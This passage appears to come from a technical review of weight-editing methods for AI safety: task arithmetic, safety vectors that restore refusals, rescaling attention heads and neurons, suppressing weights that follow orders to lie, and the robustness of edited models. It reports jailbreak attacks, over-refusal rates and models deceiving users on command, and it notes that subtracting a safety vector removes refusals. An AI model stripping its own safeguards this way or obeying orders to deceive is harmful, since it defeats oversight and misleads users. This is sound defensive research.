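There are two ways to violate it. A vector may simply affect inputs outside its own task, as when a toxic vector also contains knowledge of grammar. Two vectors may also interact, because layers act one after another and their effects multiply. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. Vector A adds 0.2 to the first weight and vector B adds 0.2 to the second. With both applied at strength $\alpha$, the network multiplies its input by

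$$(1 + 0.2\alpha)(1 + 0.2\alpha) = 1 + 0.4\alpha + 0.04\alpha^2$$

The middle term is the sum of the two separate effects, and the last term is their interaction. At a coefficient of 1, the interaction is a tenth as large as the sum. At a coefficient of 3, it is three tenths as large, because the interaction grows with the square of the coefficient while the sum grows in proportion to it.

To measure interference, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often a prediction on one task changed when they added the vector for another. In CLIP, these changes were rare near the original weights but became more common once the coefficients exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best coefficient is usually below 1.

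They also found that the property comes from pretraining. When they fine-tuned randomly initialised image models on single tasks, the smallest model reached an average accuracy of 48.5%. But it scored only 5.5% when the task vectors were added together, hardly better than the 5.3% it scored with no training.

One remedy is to fine-tune a linear approximation of the model. Near the original weights, the output is roughly

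$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\, W_{\text{base}} + \tau) = f(x;\, W_{\text{base}}) + \tau^\top \nabla_W f(x;\, W_{\text{base}})$$

where $\nabla_W f$ is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. This formula has no squared terms, so two vectors cannot interact, although each can still spill over onto other inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted vectors to make the smallest CLIP model forget eight tasks in turn, while keeping at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. Its average accuracy on the forgotten tasks fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary vectors and to 10.9% with linearised training. However, linearised models were usually a little worse at any single task, and they cost more to train and run.

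The requirement that tasks do not overlap is hard to meet in safety work. A request for ransomware is both harmful and a coding request, so no clean boundary separates the inputs for refusal from the inputs for programming. Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update overlapped more with a mathematics update than with the alignment update. Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, found in their image experiments that vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, except where tasks shared a skill such as reading digits.

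Later theory connects this geometry to disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) identifies a condition that is sufficient for disentanglement and makes weight vectors perpendicular. The condition is hard to impose directly, so the paper's method, OrthoReg, encourages perpendicular weight vectors during fine-tuning. OrthoReg improved several existing forms of task arithmetic.

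### Restoring refusals with a safety vector

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed to repair this by addition, a method they call RESTA. Their safety vector $\delta$ is the difference between a safe model and an unsafe version of it:

$$\delta = W_{\text{safe}} - W_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad W' = W_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\delta$$

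Subtracting the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's gives a vector that contains both helpfulness and refusal, because chat training teaches both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned the safe chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The resulting model is less safe but about as capable, so subtracting its weights from the safe model's should give a vector that contains mainly safety. This method requires building an unsafe model first, and anyone with the vector could subtract it to remove refusals.

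They tested the repair on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it separately for instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, for code and for mathematics. For each task they tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. They made one safety vector for full fine-tuning and another for LoRA, and used each for all five tasks with $\gamma = 0.5$. Some versions of the repair also used DARE, which resets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate.

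The share of unsafe answers, averaged over three existing collections of harmful questions, fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in the LoRA models and from 9.2% to 1.5% in the fully fine-tuned ones. The share for the original Llama-2 was about 1.5%. On CATQA, a collection that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote, the share fell from 33.6% to 12.2% in the LoRA models and from 22.2% to 4.3% in the fully fine-tuned ones. They had drawn the 100 training questions from CATQA, so the other three collections are a better test of whether the repair generalises.

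Without DARE, adding the vector lowered scores on the fine-tuned tasks only slightly, by an average of 2.41% of the original score in the LoRA models and 0.47% in the others. The largest loss in the LoRA models was in code, where the share of problems solved fell from 15.85% to 14.63%, a difference of two problems on a test of 164. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not report over-refusal, the most likely side effect of a vector that adds refusals.

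The repair was weaker in other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, it reduced the LoRA models' unsafe rate from 53.6% to 27.4%. Llama-2 was already less safe in Vietnamese (10.2%) than in English (2.2%), but the repaired models' rate was still well above 10.2%. The weaker repair fits the finding that safety neurons located with prompts in different languages overlap only partly.

### Keeping only part of the safety vector

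A safety vector made by fine-tuning also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm these changes can do by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a dataset of jailbreaks. Refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, rose from 87% to 98%. But scores fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and from 81.7 to 35.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so anyone who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

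LSSF tries to add the useful part of the vector and leave out the rest:

1. Run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, and record the output of each weight matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these outputs vary most. Put the main ones side by side as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Project the safety vector onto these directions, which keeps only $UU^\top\delta$, and add the result to the fine-tuned model.

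For each matrix, LSSF keeps enough directions to reach a chosen share of an entropy score, which measures how widely the variation is spread. The number of directions kept therefore differs between matrices. LSSF can also give the strongest directions extra weight.

In the jailbreak experiment, adding only the projected part to the original model produced the same 98% refusal rate, with scores of 68.5 on BBH and 81.9 on IFEval. Zhou and colleagues also used the method to repair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning had damaged its safety. The table compares the method with RESTA. It reports classification accuracy for the news and Yahoo tasks, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, for medical questions.

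| Fine-tuning task | Measure | Fine-tuned model | After RESTA | After LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (LoRA) | Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| | AdvBench refusals | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Yahoo question topics (LoRA) | Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| | AdvBench refusals | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical questions (full) | BLEU | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| | AdvBench refusals | 11% | 91% | 99% |

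RESTA did far worse here than in its original tests. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RESTA restored AdvBench refusals to 99% after the news task without reducing accuracy. The effect of a whole safety vector therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the fine-tuning, and results on Llama-2 do not reliably predict results on Llama-3.1.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a few directions separate from general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such separation in weight changes, but Zhou and colleagues' method, LSSF, takes its directions from the model's outputs, as Wei and colleagues did. The benchmark scores support only the narrower claim that changes along the chosen directions did little damage to the abilities tested. The comparisons also leave out over-refusal, which matters when reported refusal rates reach 100%.

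Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, changed both how to make the vector and how to add it. They produce the unsafe copy by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the safe model, following Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, in the hope of getting a vector with fewer unrelated changes. They then scale it in two stages. A single factor for the whole model sets the size of the safety vector relative to the size of the fine-tuning update:

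$$\alpha = \beta\,\frac{\lVert \tau_{\text{task}} \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Their default of $\beta = 0.1$ makes the safety vector a tenth as large as the task vector. For each layer, they also calculate an interference score $s$, which increases with the overlap between the two vectors' main directions, and multiply the safety vector by $e^{-s}$. A layer with no overlap receives the full scaled vector, and a layer with a score of 1 receives 37% of it.

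The table shows the share of unsafe answers from three specialised models built on Llama-3-8B, averaged over four sets of harmful questions. Wu and colleagues set 3.0% as their safety threshold, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Fine-tuned | After RESTA | After EnchTable | After EnchTable, MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
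| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

RESTA worked well on the code model but made the medical model nearly three times as unsafe as before. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that plain task arithmetic can fail on some tasks. Their own method improved all three models. Although task arithmetic doesn't require choosing where to edit, the method did best with a rough choice of location, when they changed only the MLP layers.

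On medical questions, the MLP version had a utility score of 0.738, where 1 means every answer is correct. The earlier method that Wu and colleagues single out for comparison scored 0.569, with 4.8% of its answers unsafe. This is evidence that the MLP version balances safety and usefulness better, though it doesn't show how much the edit itself reduced accuracy. In both studies, the unfavourable results for RESTA come from researchers proposing a competing method.

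### Subtracting a second fine-tuning run

Another way to clean up a vector is to train two copies of the model and subtract one's weight change from the other's, which cancels what the changes have in common. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) fine-tune one copy towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then use the difference as the direction of the edit. They call this method contrastive weight steering.

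Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compare a desired behaviour with a neutral control instead. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the principles in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. They also had it write a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work, which says nothing about values. They trained one LoRA on each collection and subtracted:

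$$\Delta W = B_C A_C - B_K A_K$$

Here $B_C A_C$ is the change learned from the constitution and $B_K A_K$ is the change learned from the control. Both collections teach the model a certain style and format, which the subtraction should remove.

On its own, the control made Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. So training on the constitution alone combines a gain in safety with a loss caused by the fine-tuning itself. Against attacks that escalate over several turns of conversation, constitution training raised the share of successful defences by about 15 percentage points, or by about 30 with the control subtracted. These figures cover LoRAs and a related method that steers activations. Neither training set contained harmful requests or jailbreaks. An earlier attempt to train directly on jailbreaks had generalised poorly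 to new ones.

The method also increased refusals of harmless requests by between 10 and 18 percentage points and reduced performance on coding and on using software tools. Scores for knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Results in three other model families were broadly similar, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. Lowet and Kurzeja designed the method for companies that run a model on their own servers, so they did not test it against attackers who have the weights.

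### Choosing the coefficient

The coefficient can be changed without retraining, so editors usually test a range of values. Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and kept the strongest edit that stayed within a limit on damage. For image models, the edited model could lose at most 5% of its original ImageNet accuracy. When they added several vectors, values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the ideal value varied enough that they recommend tuning it each time.

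RESTA's algebra shows what the right value would be in an ideal case. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the model by the intended task update minus $\lambda$ times the safety vector. The repair adds $\gamma$ times the same vector, which leaves

$$W' = W_{\text{safe}} + \tau_{\text{task}} + (\gamma - \lambda)\,\delta$$

The repair is exact when $\gamma = \lambda$. If fine-tuning removed 0.4 of a safety vector, adding 0.5 leaves a surplus of 0.1, which would make the model more cautious than it was originally. In practice, $\lambda$ is unknown and differs between fine-tuning runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same $\gamma$ of 0.5 for LoRA and fully fine-tuned models. The LoRA models remained less safe than the original Llama-2, while the fully fine-tuned models were slightly safer on one of the four collections, with 0.65% unsafe answers compared with 1.51% for the original.

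When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied $\gamma$ for the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, safety rose to the level of the original Llama-2 and task performance stayed close to its starting point up to about $\gamma = 1$. Zhou and colleagues could also raise the strength of LSSF considerably with little loss in BLEU. Both teams measured performance on the fine-tuned task, which might not reveal whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests.

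Lowet and Kurzeja tested both attacks and harmless requests in their sweep. As they increased the coefficient, the model resisted more attacks but answered fewer harmless requests, with no obvious stopping point. They suggest adjusting the coefficient during use, so that a company could raise it for a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks and leave it lower for everyone else. This requires keeping the adapter separate from the model, because merging the vector into the weights before releasing them gives every user the same coefficient.

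## Rescaling selected heads, neurons and weights

Rescaling multiplies chosen weights of a single model by a constant and leaves the rest alone, whereas task arithmetic multiplies the whole difference between two models' weights by one coefficient. A factor above 1 strengthens a component, a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it, 0 deletes it, and a negative factor reverses its effect. Rescaling doesn't require a fine-tuned copy of the model or a target output. But it cannot give a component a new function, so the result depends heavily on which components are chosen.

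*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) strengthened the heads and neurons that contribute to refusals. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead suppressed weights that become important when a model receives a harmful instruction.

### Finding detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

Chu and colleagues started from 51 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in only one word, so any difference in the language model's activity comes from that word. For example, one pair is a request for how to make a bomb from everyday items and the same request with "model" in place of "bomb".

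A detection head is an attention head that gives the word more attention when it is harmful. If $A(x)$ is the share of attention that the head gives to the word from the last position of prompt $x$, the head's score is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x_{\text{harmful}}) - A(x_{\text{neutral}})\big]$$

A head that gives 30% of its attention to "bomb" and 5% to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair. Most detection heads are in the early and middle layers.

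To find refusal heads, Chu and colleagues also needed the model's responses, typically a refusal to the harmful prompt and an answer to the neutral one. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response and subtracted the neutral average from the harmful one. The mean difference over all pairs is the refusal direction $d$. A head's score is the average of $o \cdot d$, where $o$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream while the model responds to a harmful prompt. They scored MLP neurons in the same way and called the highest scorers safety neurons. They reason that these neurons must process a signal that attention has already brought to their position, since a neuron can't compare words at different positions. Because the scores measure activity while the model is writing, they may also pick out components that only produce the wording of a refusal.

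The edit changes how much the chosen components add to the residual stream. A head adds $W^O z$, where $W^O$ is its output matrix and $z$ is the information it has gathered. A neuron adds its activation $a$ times its column $w$ of the second MLP matrix. Chu and colleagues doubled $W^O$ for the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and multiplied $w$ by 1.5 for the top 1% of neurons:

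$$W^O z \;\rightarrow\; 2.0\, W^O z, \qquad a\,w \;\rightarrow\; 1.5\, a\,w$$

For the same input, each chosen head contributes twice as much as before. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads.

The selection changed little when they repeated it with random samples of 80% of the pairs. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.79 to 0.97 for refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons, where 1 means identical sets. However, any two such samples share most of their pairs, and Li, Su and colleagues found much lower agreement between regions located with prompts from different sources.

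### Testing the link between detection and refusal

Chu and colleagues propose that detection heads detect the harmful word, safety neurons strengthen the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a refusal. When they set the detection heads or the safety neurons to zero, the refusal heads contributed much less to the refusal direction. Removing random heads or neurons had little effect. These results alone don't show that the detection heads drive the refusal heads, since both might respond to something earlier in the network.

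They therefore ran a patching test. While the model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced the detection heads' output with their output from the paired neutral prompt and left everything else unchanged. In five of the six models, this removed 19.5% to 34.6% of the difference in refusal-head activity between the two prompts. The reverse swap, which put the detection heads' output from the harmful prompt into the neutral run, produced 39.4% to 70.6% of the difference. So the detection heads affect the refusal heads in these models, but the refusal heads must also receive the signal by other routes, because about two thirds or more of the difference remained after the first swap.

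Llama 3 was the exception, as the first swap removed only 0.7% of the difference and the second produced 18.2%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the route from detection to refusal is more diffuse in this model, or partly bypasses the detection heads. Yet doubling the detection heads alone raised Llama 3's rate of safe answers under attack from 72% to 97%. As in the experiments with random attention heads, changing a component can help even when the explanation for choosing it does not hold. Chu and colleagues used random components as a control when removing parts of the model, but not when scaling them, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on these particular heads.

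The components also interact. In Llama 3, scaling both sets of heads raised the safety rate against a stronger attack from 14% to 89%, but scaling the safety neurons as well lowered it to 27%.

### Safety gains, over-refusal and benchmark losses

Chu and colleagues made the scaling permanent, using the combination that had worked best for each model. They then regenerated the attacks against the edited models, which is a harder test than reusing old attacks because the attacker can adapt to the edit. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer, according to an automatic classifier, and the share of 1,000 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU.

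| Model | Safe answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% → 98% | 38.8% → 45.3% | 66.6% → 63.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% → 87% | 69.4% → 64.2% | 47.6% → 43.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% → 62% | 31.6% → 48.3% | 59.1% → 55.8% |
| Guanaco-7B | 10% → 18% | 19.7% → 26.2% | 33.8% → 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% → 70% | 18.8% → 28.0% | 74.0% → 71.3% |
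| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53% → 89% | 26.1% → 35.9% | 72.6% → 69.2% |

The mean safety rate rose from 43% to about 70%. The paper gives two figures for the edited Qwen3, and the mean is 69.7% with the lower one (83%) and 70.7% with the other. Guanaco gained least, possibly because it had less refusal behaviour to strengthen. It was the only one of the six models that often complied with plain harmful requests before editing.

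The edited models looked much safer against attacks made for the original models, with an average safety rate of 89.5% over five runs. Mistral gave safe answers to 95% of those attacks but to only 62% of the regenerated ones. Results also varied with the type of attack. The edit raised Qwen3's safety rate against PAIR, a conversational attack, from 48% to 94%, but raised Qwen2.5's only from 4% to 20%.

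A human annotator read 100 answers without knowing which model had produced them, and judged 68% of the original models' answers and 94% of the edited models' answers safe. The annotator was told to count incoherent text as safe, so these ratings cannot rule out the pseudo-detoxification found in some models after DINM edits. A search for stock refusal phrases also showed large gains, which suggests that many of the safe answers were real refusals, although the list of phrases is loose and includes "However" and "Instead".

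Mistral's over-refusal rate rose by more than half, from 31.6% to 48.3%, though Chu and colleagues call the increase in over-refusal modest. Over-refusal fell only in Llama-2, which already refused most of the harmless requests. The increase probably occurs because harmless prompts also activate the refusal heads, though more weakly. In Qwen3, these heads' signal averaged 0.98 on harmful prompts, 0.36 on harmless prompts that resembled them, and 0.26 on neutral ones. Doubling a head's output strengthens its response to all three types of prompt.

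Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by an average of 2.0 points according to the published scores, although the paper reports a loss of 1.7. The largest single loss was Qwen2.5's drop from 79.2% to 71.6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Perplexity rose in all six models.

### What happens at higher factors

Scaling heads by a larger factor can lower a model's safety rate. Scaling the top 3% of heads by 2.0, with the neurons unchanged, gave Llama-2 a safety rate of 85% under attack. Raising the factor for refusal heads to 3.0 lowered this to 53%, and raising it to 4.0 lowered it to 5%. With both sets of heads scaled by 4.0, all six models gave safe answers less than 10% of the time.

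Rescaling can also sharply reduce general ability. When Chu and colleagues raised the scaling factor for detection heads from 2.0 to 3.0, Qwen3's MMLU score fell from 70.3% to 43.5%. This may happen because oversized contributions drown out other information in the residual stream, including what the model needs for a coherent refusal.

The best factor also depends on the model, so an editor has to test the settings on each one. With the factor for heads held at 2.0, raising the factor for safety neurons from 1.5 to 2.5 raised Guanaco's share of safe answers from 40% to 83% but lowered Llama 3's from 98% to 9%.

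### Suppressing weights that respond to a harmful order

Strengthening refusal does little about orders that a model would not normally refuse. For example, many models comply when a system prompt tells them to deceive their users. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues looked for the weights involved in following such orders and suppressed them. Their method needs no training or examples of good answers, and building the edit for an 8-billion-weight model takes less than two minutes on one GPU.

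They began with 25 general-knowledge questions, each with an order to answer falsely and an order to answer truthfully. Every weight matrix multiplies an input vector, and each coordinate of that vector is an input channel. For each prompt, they took the Euclidean norm of a channel's values over all the tokens, as Wanda scores do over a whole dataset. Averaging over prompts gives $n^F$ for orders to answer falsely and $n^T$ for orders to answer truthfully. The contrast for the channel is

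$$c = v\,n^F - (1 - v)\,n^T, \qquad v = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

The contrast is positive only if $n^F$ is more than $1/r$ times $n^T$, so a smaller $r$ requires a larger difference. For lying, $r = 0.37$, which makes $v$ about 0.27, and a channel must be more than about 2.7 times as active under an order to lie.

| Channel | $n^F$ | $n^T$ | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 1 = +0.89 |
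| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.73 × 1 = −0.19 |

Only the first channel has a positive score, even though the second is also twice as active under the order to lie. A weight's score is its magnitude times its channel's contrast, so on the first channel a weight of 2 scores 1.78 and a weight of 0.5 scores about 0.45. The method multiplies the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by $1 + \alpha$. A selected weight of 2 becomes 1.5 if $\alpha$ is −0.25, 0 if $\alpha$ is −1, and −0.5 if $\alpha$ is −1.25.

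Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model on separate validation questions, subject to limits on side effects. For lying, the best setting always deleted the selected weights or reversed their sign, so this kind of rescaling is closer to pruning than to weakening a component.

The 4% figure overstates the size of the edit. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights were on channels with a positive contrast, and most of the others selected were close to zero. Editing only the positive-score weights gave an average honesty of 85.0%, the same as the full edit, while editing only the rest gave 65.1%, close to the unedited level. In a related experiment, all the positive-score weights were in the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices, the same matrices that Chu and colleagues scaled.

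The contrast replaces the set difference that Wei and colleagues used to separate safety weights from ordinary ones. A set difference uses only the weights' ranks and ignores how much their activity differs between the two sets of prompts. In a matched comparison over four models, honesty was 13.6 points higher with the contrast than with a set difference. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, but the set difference also made the models more honest on average in the main experiment.

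### Gains in honesty and fewer sexist answers

The main test, LIARS' BENCH, uses system prompts that instruct the model to deceive users about factual statements. An answer counts as honest if it matches the answer the unedited model gives when asked plainly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also used 25 questions about gender to make a separate edit that counters instructions to give sexist answers, and tested it on 116 new requests.

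| Model | Honest answers, before and after | Sexist answers, before and after | Sexist answers, edit plus fairness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% → 87.7% | 84.5% → 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% → 90.8% | 15.5% → 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9% → 90.8% | 50.0% → 21.6% | 14.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 72.4% → 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% → 94.4% | 67.2% → 15.5% | 5.2% |
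| Published mean | 63.0% → 84.9% | 57.9% → 24.3% | 11.9% |

The honesty scores for OLMo-2-1B come from a single run with a different automatic grader. The paper's main results instead list OLMo-2-7B, whose score rose from 51.1% to 72.5%, but the published mean of 84.9% is consistent with including OLMo-2-1B. With OLMo-2-7B, the mean would be 87.2%.

A system prompt requiring honesty averaged 77.4% without any edit, and activation steering averaged 78.7%. The edit's lead over the best alternative was statistically clear in three of the five models. On a second benchmark, AI Liar, the edit raised honest answers from 54.5% to 79.4%, while the honesty prompt had almost no effect.

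The edit's advantage over prompting did not grow with model size. In OLMo-2-32B, the honesty prompt scored 82.8% on LIARS' BENCH and the edit scored 69.8%, although the edit did much better on AI Liar. An edit is most useful when the person giving the harmful order can also delete any instruction to be honest from the system prompt.

The edit and a fairness prompt worked well together against sexist answers because they often failed on different requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit alone failed on 38 of the 116 requests and the prompt alone failed on 44, but only 19 requests were in both groups. With the edit and the prompt combined, the model gave six sexist answers.

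In a preliminary check, human raters found sexist content in an estimated 53% of the original answers and 38% of the edited ones, a smaller improvement than the automatic grader found in the same sample (55% to 26%). The raters also found the edited answers the fairest and most useful, so the edit does not seem to have worked by making the text incoherent.

### What the edits change besides their target

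The edit against lying makes a model less likely to obey orders to say something false, but it does not make the model honest in general. On LIARS' BENCH prompts that pressured Llama-3.1-8B to lie without ordering it to, the share of honest answers rose only from 4.4% to 5.4%. In a separate comparison, edits built from requests for fictional or mistaken answers reduced lying more than edits built from explicit orders to lie.

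The two behaviours also share some weights. Editing Llama against sexism, without using any prompts about lying, raised its honesty on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what they remove is a general mechanism for following instructions to produce content the model would otherwise avoid.

The models also need some of those components for legitimate requests. The honesty edit reduced four of the five models' compliance with requests for false statements in stories, role-play and counterfactuals by 8 to 29 points. Llama's compliance fell from 96.7% to 68.0%, and for role-play alone from 98% to 54%. The models rarely refused outright and usually corrected the false claim instead, for instance by having a character admit that it was untrue. The edit against sexism also reduced compliance with harmless style instructions, such as writing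 like a pirate. Llama's compliance fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 87.5% to 66.7%. There were only 24 of these instructions, so each one changes the score by about four points.

Although each edit stayed within a limit on perplexity, MMLU accuracy fell. The drop was 0.5 to 5.4 points after the edit against sexism, and after the honesty edit it averaged 3.4 points and reached 8.4 in Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 6.2 points on average, with the largest drop in Phi-4-mini, from 65.4% to 53.4%. Worse instruction following is predictable when an edit works by making a model less obedient.

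The edit worked less well in conversations where the model had already given an answer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested these with edits made from 200 pairs of prompts. Honest answers rose from 21.4% to 90.3% in Llama and from 60.7% to 86.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 68.0% to 66.2% in Phi and from 58.4% to 51.3% in Falcon. On single-turn prompts in formats that the edit had not used, all four models answered honestly more than 93% of the time. The edit mostly affects how a model processes the order to lie, and the researchers suggest that it bypasses the ability to lie without removing it.

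### Adding to selected weights instead of multiplying them

Adding a vector to a neuron's input weights can change which inputs it responds to, whereas multiplying them by a constant factor can't. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Model Surgery*. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's hidden states, then selected the neurons whose input weights pointed most nearly opposite to the direction that the classifier associated with toxicity. These neurons usually stay inactive on toxic text. Adding a multiple of the toxic direction to their input weights makes them more likely to respond to such text, and their output then moves the model away from toxicity. In Llama-2-7B, toxicity on a set of provocative prompts fell from 51.4% to 5.17%, while the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 35.9 to 34.9.

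Liang and colleagues also moved from multiplying to adding, because amplifying English safety neurons had helped other languages so unevenly. If a harmful prompt in Bengali produces the wrong pattern of activity in the English neurons, amplification only makes the wrong pattern stronger. They therefore calculate a change $\Delta$ to the input weights of the safety neurons by minimising

$$\lVert X_{\text{harmful}}\,\Delta - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

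Each row of $X$ is the layer's input for one prompt, and $D$ is the gap between the English pattern and the current one. The first term closes the gap on harmful prompts, the second protects harmless ones, and the third keeps the change $\Delta$ small. The method also restricts $\Delta$ to a low rank. As with ROME and MEMIT, a formula gives $\Delta$ without training. On 313 harmful requests, the edit reduced Qwen2.5-3B's unsafe answers from 64 to 4 in Chinese, but only from 157 to 112 in Bengali.

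## What Brown et al. found about the robustness of edited models

The side effects described so far show up mostly on ordinary benchmarks and harmless requests, which do not test general robustness. In 2023, Brown and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measured how editing affects robustness, but only in image models. The main results concern VGG16, an older convolutional network; a Vision Transformer (ViT), which handles patches of a picture much as a language model handles tokens; and CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. They did not test language models, which they describe as an important application of editing. Their paper first appeared at a workshop as *Robustness of edited neural networks*, and they later renamed it *Edit at your own risk*.

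Brown et al. found that editing generally made the models less robust. They also found that methods with less freedom to change the weights tended to do less harm, though with important exceptions.

### The editing tasks and methods

Two kinds of task use pairs of pictures. In the vehicles-on-snow task, taken from Santurkar and colleagues, one picture shows a vehicle on an ordinary road and the other shows it on snow, and the edited model should give both the same label. For the synthetic tasks, Brown and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and repainted one part of each in a new style. For example, a photograph of a headland keeps its label after the mountain in it is repainted with the texture of autumn trees. Combining 17 concepts (such as mountain, road and sea) with eight styles (such as graffiti and snowy ground) gave 136 tasks.

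The CLIP tasks use labelled pictures instead, and they train the model in a broad skill rather than making a single correction. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street, and KITTI contains driving scenes in which the model estimates distances.

With pairs of pictures, an editor can aim for what Brown and colleagues call an output collision. Let $f_{\le \ell}(x)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for picture $x$, and let $x'$ be the altered picture. Then

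$$f_{\le \ell}(x') = f_{\le \ell}(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

If the two pictures produce the same vector at layer $\ell$, every later layer receives the same input for both, so the model must give them the same label. The editor therefore trains the weights to make the two vectors as close as possible.

| Method | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | Any weight in one layer |
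| Global fine-tuning for output collision | Any weight up to and including the chosen layer |
| Global fine-tuning from a layer forward | Any weight in the chosen layer and all later ones |
| Rewriting | One layer, by a low-rank matrix based on the memory account behind ROME |
| Direct low-rank editing | One layer, by a low-rank matrix that training finds freely |
| One-layer interpolation | One layer, by local fine-tuning followed by mixing with the original weights |

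A low-rank edit is small in the sense that relatively few numbers determine it. A rank-one edit to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can change all of its roughly 16.8 million entries, but two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total, determine the whole change.

Brown and colleagues introduced direct low-rank editing to find out how much of rewriting's success comes from low rank alone. Both methods add a low-rank matrix $UV^\top$ to the layer's weights. Rewriting treats the layer as a memory, uses that account to derive $V$, and trains only $U$, whereas the direct method trains both. The direct method was competitive with rewriting, and they concluded that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the rank restriction. This adds to the doubts about whether an edited layer works as a memory.

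### The shifted test sets and the two penalties

The unfamiliar inputs came from three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains ordinary test photographs with added blur, bad weather and other corruptions at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains paintings and drawings of the same kinds of object. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers misclassified. Brown and colleagues tested the edited behaviour itself by applying 19 types of corruption at all five levels to the synthetic editing pictures, which gave 95 corrupted versions of each test set.

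They call data of this kind out-of-distribution (OOD) and define two OOD penalties. Write $A(f, D)$ for the accuracy of model $f$ on data $D$, $f'$ for the edited model, and $\tilde D$ for the shifted version of $D$. The penalties are

$$P_{\text{original}} = A(f', \tilde D_{\text{original}}) - A(f, \tilde D_{\text{original}})$$

$$P_{\text{edit}} = A(f', \tilde D_{\text{edit}}) - A(f', D_{\text{edit}})$$

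The original-task penalty compares two models on the same shifted pictures, and so measures a change in general robustness. The editing-task penalty compares one model on two sets of pictures, and so measures edit robustness. A negative number means a loss in both cases. The following figures are invented to show the calculation:

| Model (invented figures) | ImageNet | Blurred ImageNet | Vehicles on snow | Blurred vehicles on snow |
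|---|---|---|---|---|
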